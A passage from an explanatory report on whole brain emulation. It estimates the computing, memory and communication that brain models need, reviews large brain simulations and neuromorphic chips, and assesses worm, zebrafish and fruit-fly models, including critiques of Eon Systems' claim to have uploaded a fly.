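An emulation needs a machine to run on, whether or not its builders understand how it works. Assessing premise 4, that computing power is in short supply, therefore partly means comparing how much a given model would need with how much existing computers provide. The result depends on the kind of computing power, because a machine can have far more arithmetic capacity than a brain model needs and still run it a hundred times too slowly.

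### Five meanings of "faster"

People usually rate computers in FLOP/s, which measures only the speed of arithmetic. A brain model also needs enough memory to hold its data, fast transfer between memory and the processors, and a way to pass spikes between chips. Each moment of brain activity depends on the one before, so the computer has to calculate the steps in order, and the time each step takes limits how fast the emulation can run.

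| Sense of "faster" | What it measures | Models that depend on it most |
|---|---|---|
| More arithmetic | Operations per second | Compartment models and chemical models, which solve many equations for each neuron |
| More memory | Bytes of storage | Any model that stores each synapse separately |
| More memory bandwidth | Bytes per second between memory and processor | Spiking networks, in which each spike affects many stored synapses |
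| Better links between chips | Bytes per second, and the delay on each message | Any model too big for one chip |
| Shorter steps | Time to finish one step and start the next | Molecular models, and any emulation that runs faster than a living brain |

Molecular dynamics uses such short time steps that it needs about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> of them for each second of brain time. Even if a machine had enough processors to compute every step in a microsecond, simulating that second would take about 16 years. Adding processors can't help once each step runs as fast as the hardware allows.

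These kinds of speed have improved at very different rates, and forecasts that extrapolate arithmetic speed (FLOP/s) use the one that has grown fastest. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has grown about 3-fold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold, and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, those rates multiply arithmetic speed by almost 60,000, memory bandwidth by about 110, and link bandwidth by about 29. Engineers call the growing gap the "memory wall". Memory size has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has about 42,400 times the arithmetic speed of Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004, but only 540 times the memory.

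### Published estimates

Published estimates for the human brain differ enormously, mainly because nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues note that estimates in the 2008 roadmap range from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP/s. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists the roadmap's estimates for three levels of detail. It also quotes Eric Drexler, who in 2019 compared AI programs with the parts of the brain that do similar jobs. Another widely cited estimate comes from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

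| What the machine would run | FLOP/s | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A network of spiking neurons (level 4) | 10<sup>18</sup> | The roadmap |
| The electrical state of each neuron's parts (level 5) | 10<sup>22</sup> | The roadmap |
| The chemistry of each cell's metabolism (level 6) | 10<sup>25</sup> | The roadmap |
| Programs that do what the brain does | Less than 10<sup>15</sup> | Drexler |
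| Programs that do what the brain does | Probably no more than 10<sup>15</sup>; less than a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 10<sup>21</sup> | Carlsmith |

Carlsmith and Drexler, like Moravec, estimated how much computing a machine would need to perform the brain's tasks with suitable software, whereas the roadmap estimated how much it would need to run a copy of the brain. So 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s might be plenty for a machine as capable as a person but far too little for a copy of a person's brain. Carlsmith's figure also excludes the resources needed to produce the software. Coefficient Giving's *New report on how much computational power it takes* explains that training uses computation and data to create software that nobody would otherwise know how to write.

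The roadmap also projected when a million dollars would buy each machine. For the spiking network, AI Impacts gives 2019 if prices followed the trend for supercomputers and 2042 if they followed that for ordinary computers. The earlier date was much too optimistic. El Capitan reaches 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, but a leading supercomputer typically costs about $600 million, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. A thousand modern AI chips could supply 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s of less precise arithmetic, which may be good enough for neurons, but they also cost far more than a million dollars.

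Schons estimates that a simple digital neuron and its synapses take 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory and 1 to 10 million operations a second. For 86 billion neurons, that comes to between 86 terabytes and 8.6 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes), and about 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows where such numbers come from. If each of 8.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> leaky integrate-and-fire neurons needs 10 operations per step, at 10,000 steps a second, the neurons need 8.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If each of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses receives one spike a second and needs 10 operations to process it, the synapses add 10<sup>15</sup>, for a total of 9.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second.

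Neurons: 8.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 10 × 10,000 = 8.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s

Synapses: 10<sup>14</sup> × 1 × 10 = 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s

The total is about 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, a hundredth of the roadmap's figure for a spiking network. This example uses event-driven simulation, in which the program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. If it updated every synapse at every step, the synapses alone would need 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s.

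The same assumptions give rough figures for smaller brains. The neuron and synapse counts below come from the *Research Report* of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025. The mouse's synapse count is calculated from its synapse density and brain volume. The last column gives the memory needed to store the strength of every synapse at 4 bytes each.

| Brain | Neurons | Synapses | FLOP/s, updating synapses only on spikes | FLOP/s, updating synapses at every step | Memory for synaptic strengths |
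|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | 6,200 | 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 25 kilobytes |
| Fly | 140,000 | 50 million | 1.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 200 megabytes |
| Mouse | 70 million | 220 billion | 9 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 900 gigabytes |
| Human | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 10<sup>16</sup> | 10<sup>19</sup> | 400 terabytes |

Zanichelli and colleagues count operations more carefully and reach similar conclusions. Their simpler model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Their more complex one divides each neuron into five compartments and lets synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with use. They find that a single modern GPU (a graphics chip of the kind that also runs most AI) could run a model of a worm or fly brain. A mouse brain would probably need a small cluster of GPUs, and a human brain a very large one. In *Building Brains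 on a Computer*, Schons estimates that the simplest models would need about 20 GPUs for a mouse brain and 20,000 for a human brain.

Simulating one compartment of a neuron with realistic ion channels can take 1,000 operations per millisecond. With five compartments per neuron, a human brain needs about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s for the neurons alone, and with a thousand, almost 10<sup>20</sup>. At that level of detail, arithmetic capacity becomes scarce again, unless trained substitutes like those of Spieler and colleagues can replace the detailed neurons. Even the more complex of Zanichelli and colleagues' two models leaves out neuromodulators, glia and lasting changes in synapses.

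### Why memory and communication run out first

For the simple human model, the synaptic strengths alone take up 400 terabytes. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and does about 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations a second. Storing the strengths takes 5,000 of these chips, which together could do 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. That is about 500 times what the event-driven model needs, so most of their computing capacity would go unused.

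The figure of 400 terabytes is also too low. The computer has to record where each synapse leads, and identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits. It may also need to store each connection's delay and the information that determines how the synapse will change. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* allows about 100 bits per synapse, or 1.25 petabytes for 100 trillion synapses. Its author made rough calculations with the help of an AI model. That much data would fill about 15,600 of the same chips.

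Memory bandwidth is a separate problem. When a spike arrives, the computer reads each affected synapse from memory and does a few operations on it. If a synapse takes up 10 bytes and needs 10 operations, the computer does one operation per byte. An H100 can read about 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes a second, so it has to do roughly 300 operations on each byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. AI programs can do this because they arrange their work as large matrix multiplications, which reuse each number many times.

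Updating every synapse at every step makes the shortage far worse. The machine would have to read 400 terabytes 10,000 times a second, or 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> bytes a second, while 5,000 H100s can read only about 1.5 × 10<sup>16</sup>. They would supply half the arithmetic needed but less than 1 per cent of the bandwidth.

The links between chips are just as much of a problem. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured the messages in a human-scale simulation that they ran on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The average message was 357 bytes, but network links are efficient only with packets of several thousand bytes, so sending each message individually would use about 4 per cent of a link's capacity. Each process (one of the separate programs that share the work) also had to send its spikes to about 19,000 others on average. The standard communication software for supercomputers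 is best at large, regular exchanges of data, roughly the opposite of this traffic.

To estimate the computing power these messages require, AI Impacts uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of links in a network that a computer can follow in a second. Eight supercomputers managed between 1 and 2 billion TEPS for every 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s. The worked example follows 10<sup>14</sup> synapses a second, so a machine like these would need between 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. That is five to ten times what the arithmetic requires, and the gap is probably wider on newer machines, since arithmetic has improved faster than communication.

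Better software can relieve these shortages. Feng and colleagues bundle messages heading the same way into larger packets. They also take advantage of how slowly axons carry signals. Spikes in their model take an average of 76 steps to reach their targets, so the computer can send most of them early, while it's still working on other things. Compared with standard communication software, these changes made the whole simulation 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast.

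Their method for saving memory is more radical, because it recalculates synapses instead of storing them. A random number generator produces the model's wiring, and it always gives the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. When a neuron fires, the computer can therefore work out again where its synapses lead and how strong they are. This takes more arithmetic, but the machine has plenty of capacity for that. In tests on a small part of the brain, a more compact index cut memory use to 65 per cent of the original, and recalculating the synapses cut it to 22 per cent.

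This works only because the synapses are random and never change. Learning changes a synapse in ways that no seed can reproduce. To copy a particular person, the computer would have to store the strengths of the synapses, because they are a large part of what the copy is supposed to preserve. Simulations can therefore reach human scale with less memory than an emulation would need, even with the same number of neurons and synapses.

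### The largest simulations

Three recent simulations show what supercomputers can do at different levels of detail.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Type of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain, Fudan University (2022) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | Simple spiking neurons |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | Detailed biophysical neurons |
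| Human brain, LineShine (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes, with 11.2 million processor cores | Leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with fixed synapses |

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes the Fudan model. The memory on each GPU determined how many neurons it could hold. With neurons firing seven times a second on average, the machine took 65 seconds to simulate one second. Schons reports that a longer run took about ten hours to simulate five minutes, a 120-fold slowdown, and attributes this to the speed of the links between GPUs. The model has only about 600 synapses per neuron, so its total is half the usual estimate of 100 trillion for the whole brain, and Schons thinks the true number is five to ten times higher.

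The Fudan model loosely represents a specific person, the mathematician Jianfeng Feng. An MRI scan of his brain guided the density of neurons and the connections between regions, but the researchers had to guess the wiring between individual cells. To test the model, they converted its spikes into the signal that a functional MRI scanner would detect and compared this with scans of Feng. Schons reports a moderate correlation. Even a strong correlation would be weak evidence of a good copy, because each point in such a scan averages tens of thousands of neurons over a second or more, so very different patterns of spikes could produce the same scan. Some of the agreement also comes from adjusting the model to fit recorded data, which is what "assimilation" in the paper's title means.

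LineShine ran twice as many synapses, and Feng and colleagues report that the simulation uses additional nodes efficiently. As they increased the size of the simulated brain along with the number of nodes, from 144 to 18,432, the main calculation kept 91 per cent of its efficiency. That fell to 77 per cent when they included the time to set up the network and finish the run. Other papers deal specifically with setting up large networks, including *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025). The largest run took a little under 50 minutes of calculation, but Feng and colleagues don't say how long a period of brain activity it simulated, so its speed relative to a living brain is unknown.

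Their model did an average of 2.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, on nodes with a combined peak of about 2.2 × 10<sup>18</sup>. It therefore used only about 1 per cent of the nodes' arithmetic capacity, as one would expect if memory and communication were the limits. A machine with ten times the arithmetic capacity but the same memory and communication links would run it hardly any faster.

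Feng and colleagues simulated normal and epileptic activity and describe how the two differed in 5,638 neurons in the part of the cortex that handles touch. The epileptic network fired more irregularly and in clusters. But they don't compare these spikes with recordings from people, and they acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of such simulations and functional MRI signals. They left out lasting changes in synapses because they considered the biological evidence too thin to set the values for a whole brain. They mainly demonstrated that their software can handle a network of this size.

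The Fugaku simulation shows how much computing power detail requires. According to Feng and colleagues, Kuriyama and colleagues simulated the mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, at an estimated 7.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. That is about 800 million operations per second for each neuron, compared with about 280,000 on LineShine. Giving every neuron in a human brain as much computing power as those mouse neurons received would take a sustained 7 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, or about 40 times El Capitan's theoretical peak.

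A smaller model can be much better tested. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, has a model of a column of mouse visual cortex with 230,000 neurons. An earlier publication on this column, which Schons describes, covered about 52,000 neurons, fewer than one-millionth as many as the human-scale simulations. Researchers adjusted the neurons' connections until their firing matched recordings from living mice. An emulation would have to pass much stricter tests of this kind, and simulating more neurons doesn't bring anyone closer to passing them.

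None of these figures includes the computing needed to fit a model to data, which Zanichelli and colleagues consider too variable to estimate. Fitting could take far more computing than a single run. Trying a million settings of the Fudan model, with one simulated second for each, would take the full machine about two years at 65 seconds a try. Faster computers could therefore help with fitting even when existing machines can handle a single run, provided that researchers have data to fit.

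### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate some features of the brain. They usually put memory and processing close together, which reduces the data traffic between them, and do most of their work only when a spike arrives. Engineers hope this will also save energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, whereas a leading supercomputer uses tens of megawatts.

IBM's TrueNorth chip, from 2014, has a million neurons and 256 million synapses. Hala Point, a system that Intel built from its Loihi chips for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, has over 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take 75 Hala Points to match the number of neurons in a human brain, but almost 800 to match the number of synapses. One Hala Point has sixteen times as many neurons as a mouse brain, but only a little more than half as many synapses. So neuromorphic hardware reduces the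 movement of data, but a human brain emulation would still need somewhere to store 100 trillion synapses.

Much of the saving comes from the event-driven method, which in the worked example cut the human total from 10<sup>19</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s on any hardware. Some GPU software already supports this method, although Zanichelli and colleagues say this is far from common. *Fast simulations of highly-connected spiking cortical models using GPUs* (2020) reports that the GPU simulator GeNN outperformed both neuromorphic systems and clusters of ordinary processors on a standard model of a small piece of cortex. The comparison is several years old, but it shows that a brain-like design doesn't guarantee the fastest brain simulation.

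When many neurons fire at high rates, keeping track of the spikes can take more computation than the method saves. Neurons with realistic ion channels also change continuously between spikes, so the chip has to keep updating them even when no spikes arrive. A more basic risk is that neuroscientists will discover that emulation needs a different type of neuron from the one built into the chip's circuits. While the right level of detail is unknown, a programmable GPU is the safer choice, even if it wastes most of its arithmetic.

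### Running faster than real time

An emulation needn't run at the speed of the original brain. The fastest axons carry signals at about 100 metres a second, while optical fibres carry them at about 200 million. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, while transistors can switch billions of times. These differences are the basis for Chalmers's suggestion that an emulated brain might think faster on faster hardware. An emulated person running a thousand times faster than a biological brain would experience a year in about nine hours.

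A FLOP/s figure alone doesn't show whether a machine can run an emulation. In a discussion of Carlsmith's report, *Joe Carlsmith with a really detailed report on computational upper bounds*, a commenter points out that emulating a human-sized brain at normal speed and a hamster's brain at a thousand times normal speed takes about the same FLOP/s. The hamster emulation needs roughly a thousandth of the memory but has to finish each step in a thousandth of the time, so a machine that is ideal for one emulation could be useless for the other.

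Running the worked example's human model a thousand times faster requires no more memory, but the machine has to do a thousand times as much work each second. If each spike requires reading 10 bytes per synapse, the machine has to read 10<sup>18</sup> bytes a second, which would take more than 300,000 H100s even if every read were perfectly efficient. Spreading the model over so many chips also increases the communication between them.

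If an emulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the computer has 100 microseconds to calculate each step at normal speed, but only 0.1 microseconds at a thousand times normal speed. A single hop between LineShine's nodes takes about one microsecond, so the machine couldn't exchange spikes between nodes at every step.

Spikes take time to cross the brain, which gives an emulation some time to pass them between chips. At 1,000 times the brain's speed, a spike that takes 10 milliseconds to cross a living brain would have 10 microseconds to cross the machine, enough for several network hops. The timing might work if the builders put neurons with short connections on the same chip and sent only the slower, long-distance spikes across the network. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that the benefits of adding nodes diminish gradually. When they spread a model of half a brain over eight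 times as many nodes, it ran about 5.7 times as fast, because the computer could no longer overlap all the communication with other work.

The Fudan model ran 65 times slower than real time, so running it a thousand times faster than real time would take a 65,000-fold improvement. This would take about 20 years at the rate that peak arithmetic speed has grown, almost 50 at the rate for memory bandwidth, and more than 60 at the rate for bandwidth between chips. A forecast that uses the wrong trend could therefore be off by decades. Larger machines and better software could shorten these times, but the trends could also slow down.

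Small brains are much better suited to high-speed emulation. A fly-sized model fits on one chip, which avoids delays between chips, and researchers could use it to run months of simulated learning in much less time. For a human emulation, speed would be most useful for work that is mainly thinking. Conversations with ordinary people would seem extremely slow to it, and laboratory experiments would take as long as they do now. If such experiments take up a tenth of the time on a research project, even an infinitely fast emulation could finish the project at most ten times faster.

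## Tests on the smallest brains: worm, fish larva and fly

Small animals let researchers test premise 4 separately from the others. If a model of an animal's brain runs easily on ordinary hardware but doesn't behave like the animal, more computing power won't fix it, and the problem is probably in the data or the theory.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. A simple model of them needs about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> FLOP/s, thousands of times less than a laptop supplies. Even a detailed model, with 1,000 compartments per neuron and 1,000 operations per compartment per millisecond, would need only about 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s, which a single graphics chip can provide. A fruit fly's brain has several hundred times as many neurons, but a simple model of it also fits on one chip.

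This reasoning applies only to coarser models, because simulating every molecule would be out of reach even for a worm. Researchers could also still run short of computing power when they fit a model to data.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring diagram

John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986. Their laboratory in Cambridge had planned to assemble it by computer. The biologist Gerry Rubin, who joined the laboratory as a graduate student in 1971, recalls in IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that it took about two years to realise the computers were nowhere near powerful enough. The researchers instead printed the images on photographic paper and traced the neurons by hand with coloured markers.

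So faster computers would have helped with the mapping but were much less important for running a model afterwards. The fastest supercomputers of 1986 could already do more than 10<sup>9</sup> operations a second, about 30 times what the simple worm model needs.

The diagram had gaps, however. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* describes a major one in the ventral cord, the bundle of nerve fibres along the worm's belly, and criticises earlier researchers for filling it by assuming that some neurons were typical of others. The worm is otherwise an ideal subject, because researchers can recognise the same neurons in every worm and the connections are much the same across worms, so they can pool measurements from many of them.

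Since 2011, volunteers in the OpenWorm project have been building a simulation of the whole worm, including its muscles, and the fluid around it. They have produced models of the nervous system and of a moving body, but not a simulated worm with a real worm's full range of behaviour. However, Zanichelli and colleagues report that models based on the connectome, some with simulated bodies, now reproduce specific behaviours.

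In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) clarified one reason for the slow progress by measuring how signals travel through the worm's head. They activated one neuron at a time using optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. As they did so, they watched the others through a microscope, using a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active. For 23,433 pairs of neurons, about a quarter of the possible one-way pairs in the worm, they measured whether the first neuron excited or inhibited the second, how strongly, and how quickly.

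The results differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring, partly because of extrasynaptic signalling, in which a neuron releases chemicals that drift to neurons it has no synapse with. Randi and colleagues established this with mutant worms that lack part of the machinery for releasing such chemicals. An electron microscope can't show which neurons these signals reach, so even a perfect wiring diagram would omit them. The measured atlas also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did.

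Modellers can now test their simulations against the atlas. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from December 2025, models a core group of neurons involved in choosing between crawling forwards and reversing. The researchers repeated Randi and colleagues' experiment in simulation, stimulating each neuron in turn and recording where the activity of the others settled. Without stimulation, the model settled into a state that favoured forward crawling. Comparing simulated responses with the atlas is a much stricter test than checking whether a simulated worm moves realistically, but this model covers only a small part of what a worm does. No model yet meets the same standard for all 302 neurons.

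### Why different models can fit the same recordings

Even if researchers found every missing signal, they would still need to know how strong each connection is and how each neuron responds to its inputs. A connectome gives only the number of synapses between two neurons. Researchers can try to infer these properties from recordings of activity, but many different answers may fit the same recordings.

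Suppose neuron C receives signals from neurons A and B, and its response is the sum of the two signals, each multiplied by the strength of its connection. When A and B each send a signal of 1, C responds with 6. The two connections could have strengths of 5 and 1, 3 and 3, or 9 and −3. If A and B always send equal signals, neither more recording nor a faster computer can reveal which pair is right. Silencing B can, because C's response to a signal of 1 from A would then be 5, 3 or 9.

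In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder showed how common this problem can be. They studied the circuit that controls part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters, where a few groups of neurons fire repeatedly in a fixed order. They modeled it with three neurons and ran more than 20 million versions with different neuron properties and synaptic strengths. Hundreds of thousands of these versions produced a rhythm within the range measured in real animals, and some of them had very different settings.

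This is partly good news for emulation, because a model may not need the exact value of every parameter. But two versions that produce the same rhythm under normal conditions may respond differently when a drug blocks one type of ion channel. A copy of an individual animal should also preserve the settings that differ between it and other animals.

In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied how far a connectome constrains the activity of a network's neurons. They simulated a "teacher" network and trained a "student" network to imitate it. The student had the teacher's exact wiring and synaptic strengths, but its neurons started with different properties. When they trained the student only to produce the same overall output, the activity of its neurons often looked nothing like the teacher's. When they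 also trained it on recordings from a small share of the teacher's neurons, the activity of the other neurons usually came to match the teacher's too.

The number of recordings needed depended mainly on how many independent patterns the network's activity contained, and much less on how many neurons the network had. If the activity of a brain with 100,000 neurons were mostly a mix of a few dozen patterns, recording from hundreds of neurons might be enough, which is encouraging for brains too large to record in full. However, the student used the same type of equations as the teacher, and researchers modelling a real brain can't count on such a match. If the worm's neurons also communicate through chemicals that diffuse between them, and the model leaves these out, more recordings might only help researchers fit the wrong model more closely.

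Zanichelli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for real data. They say that passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameters, and that datasets with both the wiring and the activity of the same animal are extremely rare. They therefore want more experiments in which researchers switch particular neurons on or off.

### Forecasting activity in a fish larva

The zebrafish larva is one of the few animals in which researchers can record most of the brain at once. It has roughly 100,000 neurons and is transparent, so a microscope can follow them in a living fish. ZAPBench, a public benchmark, uses a recording of more than 70,000 neurons in one larva as it responds to moving patterns and other visual stimuli. Competing programs receive a stretch of activity and forecast the next half-minute or so for every neuron. This tests how well they predict brain activity and not just behaviour.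 But the microscope takes only about one picture of the whole brain per second, so the benchmark can't check the timing of spikes. A program could also do well by learning statistical patterns, which would make it a simulation and not an emulation.

Adding the wiring should make such tests more informative. *A connectomics milestone*, by the Google researchers Januszewski and Jain (2026), announces a preliminary dataset, Fish Fire&Wire, that combines whole-brain activity and neural structure from the same larva. Modellers can use data like this to test whether, and by how much, knowing a fish's wiring improves the forecasts. If a model with the correct wiring forecasts no better than one with scrambled wiring, something else about the model must be wrong.

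### A fly brain with one fitted number

The adult fruit fly is the largest animal with both a complete wiring diagram and a working model of the whole brain. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the wiring diagram, or connectome, of a female fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons based on an earlier version of this connectome.

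All the neurons in the model have the same properties. Each has a voltage v, in millivolts, and an input g that fades quickly. With time in milliseconds, they change as follows:

dv/dt = (−52 − v + g) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

When v passes −45, the neuron spikes and v returns to −52. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the spike adds 0.275 to g in each receiving neuron for every synapse between the two, or subtracts that amount if the sending neuron is inhibitory. Under these equations, one synapse raises a neuron's voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts, so about 160 excitatory synapses must be active at once to make a resting neuron fire.

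Shiu and colleagues fitted only one of the model's numbers, 0.275, and took the others from earlier work on flies. To choose it, they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second and adjusted the synapses until MN9, a motor neuron that helps to extend the fly's mouthparts, fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. That response therefore isn't a prediction. But it does depend on the wiring, because when they shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations.

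The other results are more impressive. Scientists had suggested that a little-understood group of taste neurons, Ir94e, made flies more attracted to low levels of salt, but in the model, activating these neurons suppressed feeding. When Shiu and colleagues activated them in living flies, the flies were less likely to extend their mouthparts towards weak sugar solution but not towards strong solution, a difference the model had also predicted. In the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, the model correctly predicted that one group of touch neurons would strongly activate a particular cell and another group would not, even though both connect to it directly.

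Experiments were consistent with 91 per cent of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test. This figure is easy to misread because many of the predictions came from one large screen in which most results were negative. The researchers activated 106 types of neuron in living flies and checked which ones made the mouthparts extend. The model predicted that 11 types would, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent, but predicting "no" every time would have been right for 87 per cent.

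Finding 10 of the 14 active types with only one false alarm is still very good for a model with one fitted number. Outside the screen, 84 per cent of the predictions were correct. Almost all the tests checked whether a neuron would respond or affect behaviour, and Shiu and colleagues say that the model's exact firing rates are probably wrong. The score is therefore good evidence that the model has captured the main routes from taste to feeding and from touch to grooming, but it provides little evidence about whether the neurons fire at the right moments.

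A type of neuron called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies but not in the model. Phantom is inhibitory, and Shiu and colleagues suspect that it works by silencing another inhibitory neuron that normally suppresses feeding. Neurons in the model never fire unless something stimulates them, so Phantom has nothing to silence there. The model also fails for another type, Usnea, which seems to rely on neuropeptides, small signalling proteins that the model leaves out.

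The connectome also doesn't directly show which neurons are inhibitory. Software predicts each neuron's chemical messenger from the microscope images, and Shiu and colleagues assumed that the messenger glutamate always inhibits. When they assumed instead that it excites, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the rate of false alarms in the screen rose from 1 to 16 per cent.

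None of these failures came from a lack of computing power, since the model needs only about five minutes on a single processor thread to simulate one second.

Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) relied more on computing in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. They built a network of 64 types of visual neuron, connected according to the fly's wiring, but 734 parameters were unknown, such as how quickly each type responds and how strong a synapse between two types is. They used modern AI training methods to adjust these parameters until the network could detect motion in videos. Although they never trained it on recordings from flies, it predicted the responses biologists had measured in more than two dozen studies.

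This method works because the fly's visual system evolved to do a task that researchers can describe. Computing power is a promising substitute for missing measurements, at least where a circuit's purpose is known. The method is less useful for copying an individual, because training for a general task produces a model of a typical fly's visual system and can't recover what one fly has learned.

Flies are also a favourable case for emulation. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, notes that fly brains are very similar between individuals and that their wiring drives much of their behaviour, whereas learning matters much more in the mammalian cortex. Success in reproducing a fly's innate feeding and grooming may therefore not carry over to a mouse.

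### Eon Systems' "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks around a sandpit, cleans dust off itself and eats slices of banana, next to a display of flickering neurons. A few days later, its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Most of the neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues expected that to take decades.

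Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the demonstration worked. Most of the parts already existed. The brain was Shiu and colleagues' model, and Philip Shiu himself was on the team. The body was NeuroMechFly, a simulation based on scans of a real fly, with 87 joints. Eon connected them in a loop:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons.
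2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads the activity of a few neurons and converts it into commands such as "turn" or "groom".
4. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses next.

A signal in the brain model can cross about eight synapses in 15 milliseconds, and the body can't respond to anything that happens during that time. Eon concedes that this may be too slow for some behaviours.

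Most of the dispute is about step 3. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. Eon's team chose a handful of them. Two, DNa01 and DNa02, control turning, another type controls walking speed, and another triggers grooming. The team set by hand how strongly each one affects the body. The signals then go to separate programs, called controllers, that can already make the body walk because their designers trained them to imitate real flies. So the brain model can trigger walking, but the controllers determine how the legs move.

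Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that you could replace the whole connectome with a short script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk forward) and get much the same video. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into leg movements, and Eon's system contained none of them. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body already able to balance and walk can turn even random signals into something that looks like behaviour, which hides the brain model's mistakes. Carboncopies makes this criticism even though it promotes brain emulation.

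Despite these criticisms, the brain model may still have been doing something useful. Shiu and colleagues had already tested its feeding and grooming circuits against living flies. But the video adds hardly any evidence. Eon could have tested whether the wiring mattered by running the same demonstration with scrambled connections, but its post reports no such test.

Eon's own post is much more cautious than Andregg's announcement. It describes the visual activity in the demonstration as "decorative", because it had little effect on what the fly did. It says that learning, hunger, hormones and other internal states are largely missing, and that the result doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour. The virtual fly would therefore probably not meet the minimum requirements that Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, set for an emulation.

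Andregg replied to the critics that uploading comes in different levels. That is reasonable for emulation, since the roadmap's scale also has levels. But "uploading" usually means transferring a particular individual, which corresponds to level 5 or above, and nothing in the virtual fly came from an individual fly's memories. Preserving Hope adds that if Eon's system counts as a partial upload, then Shiu and colleagues' model was already one before it had a body.

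Carboncopies suggests better tests, which researchers could run without video. A real fly has a ring of neurons that works as an internal compass, with a patch of activity that moves around the ring as the fly turns. An emulated fly should have a patch that moves in the same way, and the fly should respond differently to food when it is hungry.

### The male fly connectome and the games

Eon's model had no nerve cord because the 2024 connectome covered only the brain. Two newer maps cover both the brain and the nerve cord. One, of a female fly, appeared in *Nature* on 8 June 2026, according to AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (2026). HHMI Janelia first announced the other, of a male fly, in October 2025 in *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025). Berg, Beckett and colleagues published the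 full account in *Cell* on 3 September 2026 as *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026). Januszewski and Jain, who worked on the male map, report that it has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections.

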